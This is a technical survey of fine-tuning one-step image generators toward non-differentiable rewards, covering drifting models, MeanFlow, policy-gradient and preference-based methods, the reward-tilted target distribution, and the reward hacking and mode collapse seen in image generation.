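# Fine-tuning one-step image generators toward a reward without reward gradients: methods, reward hacking and mode collapse

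## One-step generators, reward functions and the distribution that fine-tuning aims at

A one-step image generator is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture in a single pass. The better-known diffusion models also start from noise, but they run the same network many times, removing a little noise each time until a picture remains. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023) say in *Consistency Models* that this procedure takes 10 to 2,000 times the computation of a single-step model, which makes one-step generators appealing when pictures have to be produced quickly or on modest hardware.

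A generator first learns to imitate a large collection of images, but its developers usually want something narrower, such as pictures that people prefer or that contain the objects the prompt asks for. If a program can score a finished picture for such a quality, the score can act as a reward, and further training (fine-tuning) can shift the generator toward pictures that score well. The most direct way uses the reward gradient, which is the derivative of the score with respect to the image. Backpropagation carries it from the scoring program through the picture and into the generator's weights. Some rewards have no such derivative, and for others it takes too much computation. Fine-tuning must then use only the reward's values or the ranking they give. These methods are called "reward-gradient-free", although the generator still learns by ordinary gradient descent.

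### From noise to a picture

The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution and a condition c, which is a text prompt or a class label such as "goldfish", and returns an image x = G(z, c). In many systems G returns a compressed code, which a fixed decoder expands into pixels. The same z and c always give the same image, so all the variety among images for a given c comes from z.

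Drawing many values of z therefore produces a distribution of pictures, called the pushforward of the Gaussian under G. Sampling from it takes one network call per picture. Computing the probability of a given picture is harder, because it requires accounting for every z that produces that picture.

Papers mostly compare generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers run a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network that classifies photographs, and summarise the internal features of each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ. With r for real and g for generated,

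FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

FID is zero when the two summaries match, and a lower FID means they are closer. It depends on the dataset, the resolution and the number of images, so FIDs from different set-ups are not comparable.

### Training a one-step generator

Many one-step generators are distilled from diffusion models, which means that a fast student network learns to imitate a slow teacher. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind Stability AI's SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. The student starts as a copy of a pretrained diffusion model. During training it receives a real image with noise added, at one of four levels up to pure noise, and has to produce a clean image in one pass. Training uses two losses. For the adversarial loss, a second network (the discriminator) learns to distinguish the student's images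 from real ones, while the student learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. For the distillation loss, the frozen teacher denoises a freshly noised copy of the student's image, and the student learns to match the teacher's reconstruction.

The paper's ablation, a short run of 4,000 iterations, gives some idea of which components matter most. The FID was 20.8 with the adversarial loss alone, 20.6 with both losses, and 315.6 with the distillation loss alone. A student that started from random weights ended at 293.6. Image quality in that test therefore depended mostly on the discriminator and the pretrained start, while the teacher's contribution showed up more in how well images matched their prompts. Later work in *ROAD* (2026) fits this reading. It describes rival recipes with as many as six training phases, and scales up a purely adversarial recipe for text-to-image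 generation.

Consistency models can also be distilled from a diffusion model, the teacher, which defines a deterministic path from each noise vector to an image. Song and colleagues train a network f so that f(xₜ, t) returns the clean image at the end of the path from any point xₜ at noise level t. They add noise to a real image, use the teacher to take one small step back along the path, feed both points to the network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. A network that returned the same image for every input would avoid this penalty, so they also force f to return its input unchanged at the lowest noise level. After training, one call at the highest noise level maps noise to an image. Song and colleagues report one-step FIDs of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 (32×32 pixels) and 6.20 on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. A second call lowers these to 2.93 and 4.70. The method also works without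 a teacher, though less well.

MeanFlow needs neither a teacher nor a discriminator. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, start from flow matching, a relative of diffusion that connects an image x and a noise vector z by the straight line xₜ = (1 − t)x + tz. The velocity along that line is z − x. Many lines cross at any one point, though, and a flow-matching network learns the average of their velocities there. The resulting paths bend, so one long step at the starting velocity misses the end. MeanFlow learns the average velocity u over a whole stretch of time, from r to t, instead of the velocity v at an instant. By definition (t − r)u equals the integral of v from r to t, and differentiating both sides with respect to t gives

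u = v − (t − r) du/dt.

This identity removes the integral, so its right-hand side can serve as a training target. Training replaces v with z − x, the velocity for a single pair of image x and noise z, and uses the network's own time derivative. The whole right-hand side is held fixed while the network is updated. Computing the extra derivative took less than 20% of total training time in the paper's implementation. Sampling is a subtraction, x = z − u(z, 0, 1), and reached an FID of 3.43 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels.

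Drifting models do without the path altogether. Training a network already moves its outputs a little at every update, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, decide explicitly where each output should move. Their drift field assigns a direction V(x) to every generated sample x. A kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖/τ) measures how close another sample y lies, and the temperature τ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. The kernel-weighted mean of the real images near x pulls x toward the data. The method computes the same mean for the generated images near x and subtracts it, which turns a pull into a push. The position of x cancels out, so that

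V(x) = Σ w(y⁺) y⁺ − Σ w(y⁻) y⁻,

where y⁺ runs over real images, y⁻ over generated ones, and the weights in each sum add up to one. Ni, Mei and Xu (2026), in *CoDrift*, credit the push with discouraging mode collapse, since it drives generated samples away from one another. In practice the sums run over a small batch, which, as *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows* (2026) notes, changes how they come out but leaves the structure of attraction and repulsion intact.

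The generator absorbs the drift by regression. Its loss is

L = E ‖G(z) − sg(G(z) + V(G(z)))‖²,

where E is the average over noise vectors and sg, for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat the shifted sample as a constant. Each update thus moves the picture a little way toward its shifted position, and no derivative ever passes through V. This makes the scheme unusually open to reuse: any rule that gives each sample a direction can take the place of V, including a rule built from reward rankings.

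Swapping the real and generated distributions flips the sign of V, so V must be zero when the two match. For drift fields in general, however, zero drift does not guarantee a match. Deng and colleagues prove that it does for their kernel only in special cases, give a heuristic argument for other cases, and observe that images improve as the drift shrinks. They compute the drift on features from a pretrained image encoder because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of resemblance. Their one-step FID on ImageNet at 256×256 is 1.54 with a decoder and 1.61 directly in pixels. Both are better than MeanFlow's 3.43, but MeanFlow had no such encoder to guide its training.

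*Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that only map noise to data, such as drifting models, from models that learn jumps between noise levels, such as consistency models and MeanFlow. When either kind goes from pure noise to a clean image in a single jump, fine-tuning can treat it as a function G(z, c).

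### What a reward function measures

A reward function r(x, c) takes a finished image x, often with its prompt c, and returns a number. The target reward is the reward function that training optimises.

File size is the simplest reward. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) fixed the resolution at 512×512, compressed each image as a JPEG, and rewarded small files in one task and large files in another. These tasks have little practical use, but they test fine-tuning well because captions rarely mention file size, so prompting cannot produce the effect and any change must come from the fine-tuning.

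Other rewards measure whether an image matches its prompt. GenEval is a benchmark of 553 prompts about the presence, number, colour and position of objects. An object detector finds the objects in the image, and fixed rules are used to check them against the prompt, for example whether there are three apples. Text-recognition rewards use a program to read the text in the image and compare it, character by character, with the words the prompt requested. CLIP gives a less strict measure. It is a pair of networks that place images and captions in a common space, and the reward is the similarity between the image's position and the prompt's.

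Other reward functions predict human preferences. The LAION aesthetic score predicts a rating between 1 and 10 for a picture without using the prompt. Black and colleagues report that it was trained on 176,000 human ratings and that the highest-rated pictures are mostly artwork. They describe the predictor as a linear model on top of CLIP features, but *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a multilayer perceptron, so two papers that report an "aesthetic score" may not have used the same scorer. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 also use the prompt, and all three were trained on people's judgements of generated images. HPSv3 is by far the largest of the three because it builds on a large vision-language model, a network that processes pictures and text together.

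For fine-tuning, the important difference between these rewards is whether they have a usable gradient. GenEval's score stays the same under almost any tiny change to the pixels, but jumps when the detector finds or loses an object. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't be used to improve a picture. The same is true of a count of correct letters. Black and colleagues also built a reward in which one model describes the picture in words and another compares the description with the prompt, but gradients can't pass back through the words. A reward that is accessed through another company's interface and returns only a number provides no gradient either.

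CLIP, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and the aesthetic score are neural networks, so they have gradients. The obstacle is the memory needed to backpropagate through them, which is small for a light scorer and very large for HPSv3. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) backpropagated through HPSv3 for a baseline in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, and had to cut the batch to two images to avoid running out of memory. Their own method, which only ranks images, used a batch of sixteen.

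JPEG file size falls between the two cases. Common JPEG libraries do not support differentiation, so many papers treat file size as a non-differentiable reward. However, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reimplemented the algorithm in differentiable form and trained on the gradient. Success with a JPEG reward therefore shows that a method can work without a gradient, but not that the task requires such a method.

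### The reward-tilted distribution

Maximising the expected reward and nothing else has an unwelcome solution. For each prompt the best generator would return the highest-scoring picture it could find, every time, however strange that picture looked. Most of the methods for one-step generators therefore aim at a compromise between the reward and a reference generator, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning. If p_ref(x) is the distribution of the reference generator for a given prompt, the target is

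q∗(x) = p_ref(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β r(x)) over the reference and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reward-tilted distribution. The number β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the reward counts, and at β = 0 nothing changes. Lee and colleagues write the target in this form, as do Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*. Jiang and colleagues divide the reward by λ, which is 1/β, so in their notation a large value means caution.

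The exponential is not an arbitrary choice. Suppose the aim is a distribution q with a high expected reward that also stays close to the reference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p_ref) = E_q[log q(x) − log p_ref(x)], measures the departure: it is zero when q equals p_ref and positive otherwise. With a price of 1/β per unit of departure, the quantity to maximise is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − (1/β) KL(q‖p_ref).

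Writing out the divergence and taking 1/β outside gives

J(q) = (1/β) E_q[β r(x) + log p_ref(x) − log q(x)].

The first two terms in the brackets are the logarithm of p_ref(x) exp(β r(x)), which by the definition of q∗ equals Z q∗(x). Substituting that,

J(q) = (1/β) E_q[log Z + log q∗(x) − log q(x)] = (1/β) [log Z − KL(q‖q∗)].

Z does not depend on q, so J is largest when KL(q‖q∗) is zero, which happens exactly when q = q∗. The tilted distribution q∗ is therefore the unique maximizer of J for a penalty weight of 1/β.

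A small example illustrates the effect of β. Suppose that for the prompt "a dog" the reference generator returns photographs with a share of 0.90, drawings with 0.09 and oil paintings with 0.01. The reward is 0 for a photograph, 1 for a drawing and 2 for an oil painting. At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.219, gives the shares in the second row below.

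| β | Photographs | Drawings | Oil paintings | Expected reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 2.49 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

At β = 1 the generator should still return mostly photographs. At β = 3 each point of reward multiplies an image's odds by e³, about 20, so a two-point advantage turns odds of 90 to 1 against oil paintings, relative to photographs, into about 4.5 to 1 in their favour. At β = 10 almost all the images are oil paintings. With β = 3, J is higher for the tilted shares (0.64) than for leaving the generator alone (0.11) or switching to oil paintings entirely (0.46).

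In the target distribution, two oil paintings with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference, so even at β = 10 the target contains the full range of oil paintings that the reference could produce. A generator that kept returning one good oil painting would not match this target. An image with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the target, whatever the value of β.

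The value of β also means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. A setting of β = 20 in one paper may therefore be weaker than β = 1 in another. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the target distribution, because Z cancels it. This is convenient for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, which determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

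### Two failures and how to see them

Reward hacking occurs when the target reward rises but the quality it is meant to represent stagnates or falls. For example, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, optimising too much for large JPEG files led the generator to produce images that had strong fine-grained texture but had lost their subject. The usual check is a held-out score, a measure of quality or preference not used in training.

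Mode collapse is the loss of kinds of image that the intended target distribution keeps. Losing the dog photographs would count as collapse at β = 1, where they make up three quarters of the target, but not at β = 10, where the target contains almost none.

Pairwise feature distance directly measures variety. Researchers generate several pictures for one prompt from different noise vectors, pass them through an image encoder, and average the distance between the features of every pair. A low value means that the pictures look alike. A high value does not prove that the generator works well, because varied but bad pictures also score high.

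FID rises both when a generator loses variety and when its pictures are damaged, but it usually measures distance from the original data, and a tilted target differs from that data by design. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 generator toward pictures that compress poorly, with β = 20. The reward rose from 1.30 to 1.62 and the FID from 2.90 to 55.9. Some of the increase in FID comes from the change in target and some may be damage, but FID cannot separate the two.

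## Why methods built for many steps fail with one

The reward-tilted distribution is the target of fine-tuning. To reach it, a training method needs a rule for updating the generator's weights, θ, from the scores of its pictures. Most such rules come from work on diffusion models, and several of them depend on the many small random steps those models take to make a picture, but a one-step generator has no such steps.

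### Four routes from a score to an update

Suppose the aim is simply to raise the average reward J(θ) = E[r(G_θ(z, c), c)] over noise vectors z. For a single noise vector, the chain rule splits the derivative into two factors:

∇_θ r(x, c) = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓ r(x, c), where x = G_θ(z, c).

The factor ∂x/∂θ describes how the picture changes with the generator's weights, and backpropagation always provides it. The factor ∇ₓ r is the reward gradient. DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, multiplies the two. Jiang and colleagues adapted DRaFT to one step by adding a penalty on the squared distance between each latent (the compressed code that the decoder expands) and the latent that the reference generator makes from the same noise.

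A policy gradient avoids ∇ₓ r by treating the picture as a random draw from a distribution p_θ. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the derivative of the average reward is

∇_θ J = E[r(x, c) ∇_θ log p_θ(x | c)].

The method uses only the reward's value, not its gradient, and updates the generator to make high-scoring images more probable. To do this, it needs log p_θ, the log-probability of an image under the generator, and the derivative of log p_θ with respect to the weights θ.

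Other methods reweight or rank samples. The generator makes a batch of pictures, the reward function scores them, and training treats the better ones somewhat like new data. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each picture's ordinary training loss by a weight such as exp(βr), while ranking methods use only the order of the scores. Both approaches need a loss that pulls the generator toward a given picture.

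Finally, a method can estimate the slope of the reward from score differences. It scores a picture x and a shifted copy x + hu, where u is a random direction and h is a small number. The ratio [r(x + hu) − r(x)]/h approximates the slope along u. Combining the slopes along many directions gives an estimate of ∇ₓ r, which the method then uses in the chain rule. This estimate gets noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

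"Without reward gradients" excludes only backpropagation through the reward, so a method can qualify even if its reward is differentiable. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024), for instance, treats ImageReward as a black box although it has a gradient. A method that trains a surrogate reward and backpropagates through that also qualifies, because it takes only values from the target reward. A method that regresses onto a fixed target, however, may still use reward gradients. Jiang and colleagues test a one-step version of VGG-Flow as a baseline, which shifts each reference latent along a clipped version of the reward gradient ∇ₓ r and trains the generator to reproduce the result. The training loop is otherwise much like that of a drifting model.

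### The likelihood argument

The usual argument against policy gradients for one-step generators is that the update needs log p_θ(x | c). A multi-step sampler supplies it, because each step draws from a Gaussian with a simple density. A deterministic one-step generator draws nothing after the initial noise, so it has no such density to differentiate. Jiang and colleagues write that likelihoods have no closed form for these generators, and *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about few-step generators in general.

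The part about multi-step samplers goes back to DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023. They treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state consists of the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image xₜ, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. The reward arrives only at the end. Each action is a draw from a Gaussian whose mean μ_θ(xₜ, t, c) comes from the network and whose variance σₜ² is fixed. The probability of a whole path is the product of the step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

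∇_θ J = E[r(x₀, c) Σₜ ∇_θ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)],

log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant.

Each update moves the mean of every step in a path toward the point sampled at that step if the final image scores above the average reward, and away from it if the image scores below. To reuse a batch for several updates, DDPO scales each step's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to that under the earlier weights. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1, a technique from Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

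This formula uses only the probabilities of the random choices that depend on θ and lead to the picture. It doesn't require the probability of the finished picture, which would mean adding up all the paths that end there. A one-step generator has no such choice. Its only random choice is z, which follows the same Gaussian whatever the weights are, so ∇_θ log p(z) = 0. Given z, only one picture is possible, so the picture's distribution is a Dirac delta, with all the probability at a single point. *D2PO* (2026) makes this observation about deterministic diffusion samplers and concludes that direct preference optimisation is ill-posed for them.

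Averaging over z can restore a density, however, so the claim that a deterministic map supplies none is too strong. If G is smooth and invertible, and z has as many dimensions as x, then

log p_θ(x | c) = log N(z; 0, I) − log |det ∂G_θ/∂z|, with z = G_θ⁻¹(x).

The matrix ∂G_θ/∂z is the Jacobian, and its determinant measures how much G stretches volume around z. For the one-dimensional generator G(z) = az with a > 0 and the reward r(x) = −x², the density formula gives ∂log p/∂a = (z² − 1)/a, so the policy gradient is E[−a²z²(z² − 1)/a] = −2a. The average reward is −a², whose derivative is also −2a, so the policy gradient is exact in this example, with one step and no added randomness.

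For images, this calculation takes too much compute to be practical. SD-Turbo works on latents of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so its Jacobian has about 268 million entries. Backpropagation computes one row per pass, so a single image needs 16,384 passes, and the update also needs the derivative of the determinant. The usual training methods also don't ensure that the generator is invertible, so the formula may not apply at all.

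A generator has no density in the ordinary sense if its noise vector has fewer dimensions than its images. If it turns 512 random numbers into a full image, its outputs fill at most a 512-dimensional surface in the space of images, and that surface has zero volume. One can define a density along the surface, but the surface moves whenever the weights change. An image from the old generator then usually has zero probability under the new one, so probability ratios are meaningless and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference is infinite.

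For a typical one-step image generator, the log-probability therefore takes too much computation to be usable, and sometimes it doesn't exist. Available fixes either put random choices back into the sampler or approximate the log-probability.

### Obstacles that appear at two steps

Jia and colleagues studied latent consistency models with two sampling steps. Such a model maps the initial noise z to a clean latent, adds fresh noise Z to get an intermediate latent y = f_θ(z) + Z, and applies the network again to get x = f_θ(y), omitting scaling factors. The probability of sampling a given y depends on the weights, as a policy gradient requires. Jia and colleagues nevertheless identify three obstacles.

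One reason is a lack of exploration. With the prompt and the initial noise z held fixed, all variety comes from the injected noise Z, and sample images from their model become more alike as the number of noise injections falls. Sampling new values of z would add variety, but z contributes no term to DDPO's formula because its distribution does not depend on θ. DDPO can therefore compare images made from different z, but it can learn only from the changes Z made.

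The objective also loses the last step, which is deterministic. The full derivative for a two-step model is

∇_θ J = E[r(x, c) ∇_θ log p_θ(y | z, c) + (∂f_θ(y)/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓ r(x, c)],

where the second term holds y fixed. DDPO keeps only the first. Jia and colleagues call the resulting objective degenerate because it accounts for just half of the sampling process. The half that remains is still informative about the first call, but the same weights serve both calls, and their effect on the second goes unmeasured. Recovering it would take the reward gradient. With a single step the first term vanishes too, and nothing is left for a policy gradient to use.

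The remaining obstacle is the steepness of the map from a noisy latent to a clean one. Steepness is measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. When this constant is large, a tiny difference in the action can change the reward a lot, which makes policy-gradient estimates erratic. Jia and colleagues argue that a many-step sampler divides the steepness among its steps. For example, if fifty steps contribute equally to a total stretch by a factor of 100, each step stretches by a factor of only about 1.10.

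To measure steepness, they took the output of the first step, added noise at level t, and mixed in a little more random noise to create a close neighbour:

y′ = √(1 − ε²) y + εn, with ε = 0.01 and n a Gaussian noise vector.

They ran the second step on both y and y′, scored the two results, and divided the difference in score by the distance between y and y′. The average over 1,000 pairs of prompt and initial noise is their empirical local Lipschitz constant. They repeated this at noise levels 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, once with ImageReward as the score and once with autoencoder reconstruction error, a measure of image quality that needs no prompt. Both constants grew with the noise level.

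This supports the claim that denoising from higher noise is a steeper task. However, the values are average slopes in random directions, which in a space with thousands of dimensions are far below the steepest slope, so their increase with noise is more informative than their size. The highest noise level tested was 500 on a scale of 1,000, whereas a one-step generator starts at the top of the scale. The argument about dividing the steepness is also incomplete, because in a fifty-step sampler an early action affects all the later steps before anyone scores the picture. Small steps therefore don't by themselves protect the reward from large swings.

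RLCM and PSO both try to carry likelihood-based training over to fast models. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, these two policy-based baselines slightly raised the ImageReward of a two-step model, from 0.78 to 0.83 and 0.82. Jia and colleagues instead learned a differentiable substitute for the reward.

### Putting random steps back

*RL for Consistency Models* (Oertell, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLCM, which uses the fact that a consistency model can also run in several steps. The model maps noise to a clean image, the sampler adds a smaller amount of noise, and this repeats. RLCM treats each round as a decision, where the action is the network's clean image plus the new noise. The action therefore follows a Gaussian distribution with the network's output as its mean and a variance set by the noise schedule, so DDPO's clipped loss applies almost unchanged. Oertell and colleagues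 also tried a deterministic policy gradient, which needs no random actions, but they found it unstable and note that it is biased in general.

Oertell and colleagues used 8 steps for three of their tasks and 16 for the fourth, where DDPO usually needs 50 or more. Training on the aesthetic reward took up to 17 times fewer GPU hours than with DDPO, probably because shorter paths are faster both to generate and to learn from. They also compared three path lengths on this task, and longer paths allowed higher rewards. As in the two-step model, the final call adds no noise and so contributes no probability term, but with eight steps this is a small part of the path. With one step, the only noise is the initial noise, so no probability term is left and the method can't be used. A developer could train with eight steps and deploy with one, but would then be optimising the reward of images that the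 deployed generator doesn't make.

### Replacing the likelihood in preference losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs in which one picture, y⁺, beat another, y⁻. It uses the fact that the reward-tilted distribution determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, through the ratio of its density to the reference density. With λ = 1/β and the logistic function σ, its loss is

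L = −log σ(λ log [p_θ(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)] − λ log [p_θ(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)]).

The loss falls when the generator's probability for the winner, relative to the reference, rises more than its probability for the loser. Computing this again requires the missing density. Versions for diffusion models replace each log-probability with the ordinary denoising error, but Miao, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Tuning Timestep-Distilled Diffusion Model Using Pairwise Sample Optimization* that fine-tuning a distilled model with the plain diffusion loss makes its pictures blurry. Jia and colleagues attribute the blur to the steepness of the distilled map. A simpler explanation is that the loss trains the model to predict, for a very noisy input, the average of all the pictures that could have produced that input. A many-step sampler refines this average in later steps, but a one-step generator would return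 it as the finished picture.

Miao and colleagues' method, pairwise sample optimisation (PSO), therefore trains on a margin. It compares a target picture with a reference picture that the model itself generated, and increases the target's probability relative to the reference's. Since neither picture has a tractable probability, PSO uses the probabilities of whole paths. It creates the target's path by adding noise step by step, and for the reference it uses the path that generated the picture. Each step has a Gaussian density, so the loss reduces to squared errors of the tuned and pretrained networks.

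In the PSO loss that Lee, Sim and colleagues give, the sum over sampling steps starts at the second-to-last step, because the last one is deterministic. For a one-step model the sum is empty, so the loss would be log 2 whatever the weights are. Jiang and colleagues still include PSO among their one-step baselines, but their appendix describes it only in words, so it is unclear how they adapted the loss to one step.

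For their one-step DPO baseline they print the full loss. The generator produces a latent μ_θ from noise that is unrelated to the preference pair, and the reference generator produces μ_ref from the same noise. A map ψ, which is either the identity or a frozen image encoder, takes latents to the space where the method measures distance. The loss is

L = −log σ(30 [g_θ − g_ref]),

g_θ = ‖ψ(μ_θ) − ψ(y⁻)‖² − ‖ψ(μ_θ) − ψ(y⁺)‖²,

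and g_ref is the same expression for μ_ref. The general formula includes a further penalty for leaving the reference latent, but its weight was zero in the reported runs. Squared distances stand in for log-probabilities here, as if the generator placed a small Gaussian cloud around each output.

Expanding the squares shows what this substitution does:

g_θ − g_ref = 2 (ψ(μ_θ) − ψ(μ_ref)) · (ψ(y⁺) − ψ(y⁻)).

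The loss pushes every output for the prompt in the same feature direction, from the loser toward the winner, however far the output is from either picture. The push weakens as the margin grows, but nothing makes it stop when an output reaches the winner. A proper likelihood would instead depend on where the generator's pictures already lie. This baseline's modest scores are therefore evidence about this particular substitute for the likelihood.

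Lee, Sim and colleagues instead estimate the density from samples. To find how probable a picture y is, they draw N pictures yₙ from the generator and average a Gaussian kernel k_h(y, yₙ) of width h, which is large when yₙ lies close to y. They do the same for the reference generator and insert both estimates into the DPO loss. The derivative of the estimated log-density with respect to one generated picture is

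wₙ (y − yₙ)/h²,

where wₙ is that picture's share of the total kernel value. Generated pictures near the winner therefore move toward it, and those near the loser move away, which closely resembles a drift field.

Lee, Sim and colleagues prove that the loss approaches the true DPO loss as N grows and h shrinks, provided that N hᵈ also grows without limit, where d is the number of dimensions. In a one-dimensional test with 2,048 to 8,192 samples, four kinds of generator came very close to the tilted target, with a divergence of about 0.003. For images they used 12 samples by default, in the feature space of an encoder. The proof gives little support for that setting, because with h = 0.5 and 100 dimensions, hᵈ is already about 10⁻³⁰, so N hᵈ is tiny. Changing N from 8 to 24 barely affected the scores, which they take as a sign of robustness. It may also mean that the scores depend mainly on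 the local pull toward winners and hardly at all on the accuracy of the density estimate.

### A policy gradient with one fixed direction

Jiang and colleagues also built a one-step policy gradient, based on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from language-model training that compares several answers to the same prompt. Their version creates the missing randomness by perturbing the finished latent. For each noise vector z_k in a group of K, the generator computes a latent μ_k, and the action is

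a_k = μ_k + 0.05 u_k, with u_k = (z_k − mean(z_k)) / std(z_k).

The decoder turns a_k into a picture, and the reward function scores it. The method subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. This gives the advantage A_k, which is positive for pictures that beat the group average. The log-probability of the action is

ℓ_θ(a_k) = −½ mean[((a_k − μ_θ,k)/0.05)²],

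with the mean taken over the latent's dimensions. The rest is DDPO's clipped ratio, together with a penalty of weight 0.05 on the squared distance from the reference latent.

The weak point is u_k, which is a normalised copy of the input z_k, although it looks like exploration noise. Since z_k already has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, normalising barely changes it. Because u_k is computed from z_k alone, each input has exactly one perturbation, and the method would try the same direction again if the same z_k came up.

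The consequences follow from the loss. In the printed algorithm each batch of samples serves for one update, so the probability ratio equals 1 at that moment and the clipping has no effect. The reward term then moves the latent μ_k in proportion to A_k u_k. For a small perturbation, the reward is roughly

r(μ_k + 0.05 u_k) ≈ r(μ_k) + 0.05 u_k · ∇r(μ_k).

A policy gradient multiplies the reward by u_k/0.05, which gives two terms, r(μ_k) u_k/0.05 and u_k (u_k · ∇r(μ_k)). If u_k were independent of z_k, even with only one draw per input, the first term would average to zero and the second to the reward gradient. But u_k is a function of z_k, so the first term generally does not average to zero. It adds a little more of a picture's own input noise to any picture that scores above the group average, whether or not the noise improved it. The first term is probably also the larger one, because different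 noise vectors produce different pictures, while a perturbation of 0.05 changes a picture only slightly.

The scale of the loss may also matter. A Gaussian log-density sums over dimensions, whereas ℓ_θ averages over them. An SD-Turbo latent has 16,384 dimensions, so averaging is equivalent to sampling with a standard deviation of 0.05 but computing probabilities with one of 6.4. This makes the reward term 16,384 times smaller, while the reference penalty, as printed, is still a full sum. If the code follows the formula, an advantage of 1 balances the penalty once the latent has moved by about 0.012 per coordinate, roughly a quarter of the sampling standard deviation.

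This baseline hardly improved on the untuned generator in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Because of the baseline's design, this result is weak evidence about policy gradients for one-step generators in general. A fairer test would draw several independent perturbations for the same noise vector and compare their rewards, so that differences in reward come from the perturbations and not from the initial noise.

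## Weighting samples by reward and moving the generator in small transport steps

A generator can learn from reward scores even when its images have no usable probability, by training on its own higher-scoring images. The scores only select or weight the training examples, so the outcome depends on the loss that compares the generator's output with those examples. Squared error, the obvious choice, tends to blend images, so Hwang and colleagues replace it with a sequence of small transport steps.

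### Regression on the best samples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the generator only on the highest-scoring images in each batch. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on every image and weights each one's loss by its reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) explains that for diffusion and flow models, the loss being weighted is the one used in pretraining.

*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a flow-matching model that fits the weighted loss perfectly learns the distribution w(x)p(x)/Z, where p is the distribution of the training pictures and w is the weight. If the pictures come from the reference generator and w = exp(βr), this is the reward-tilted distribution.

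A one-step generator that regresses directly from noise to pictures behaves differently. Suppose it makes xᵢ = G(zᵢ) and then trains on the loss wᵢ‖G_θ(zᵢ) − xᵢ‖². The error is already zero for every pair, and no weight can change that. Hwang and colleagues therefore perturb the pictures in their SFT and RWR baselines. On CIFAR-10 they mix the picture G(zᵢ) with fresh noise and let the generator, a MeanFlow model, jump back to a clean image xᵢ. The generator then learns to produce this variation from the original zᵢ. With z⁺ and x⁺ for the best pair in a group, the losses are

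L_SFT = ‖G_θ(z⁺) − x⁺‖²,

L_RWR = Σ wᵢ ‖G_θ(zᵢ) − xᵢ‖², with wᵢ = exp(r(xᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ)/τ),

where the temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores.

### Why squared error blends pictures

The same z can lead to many variations, because the added noise differs each time and the generator never receives it as input. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the variations for one z and w₁, …, wₙ their weights. Setting the derivative of Σ wⱼ‖G(z) − xⱼ‖² to zero gives the best possible output:

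G∗(z) = Σ wⱼxⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

This is a weighted average of images. If one variation shows a dog facing left and an equally good one shows it facing right, the output with the smallest error superimposes the two. Blending different kinds of image in this way is called mode averaging.

The formula also shows that a variation's weight matters only relative to the weights of other variations of the same z. If all the variations of a poor picture are equally poor, their equal weights cancel and the generator still learns their average. Unlike in Fan and colleagues' theorem, weighting therefore makes poor pictures rarer only indirectly, when a network of limited capacity fits the heavily weighted pairs more closely.

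Their argument should also apply if the weights multiply MeanFlow's own training loss, which averages velocities along the path from noise to image rather than finished images. The baseline regresses on finished images, so its results provide little evidence about that version.

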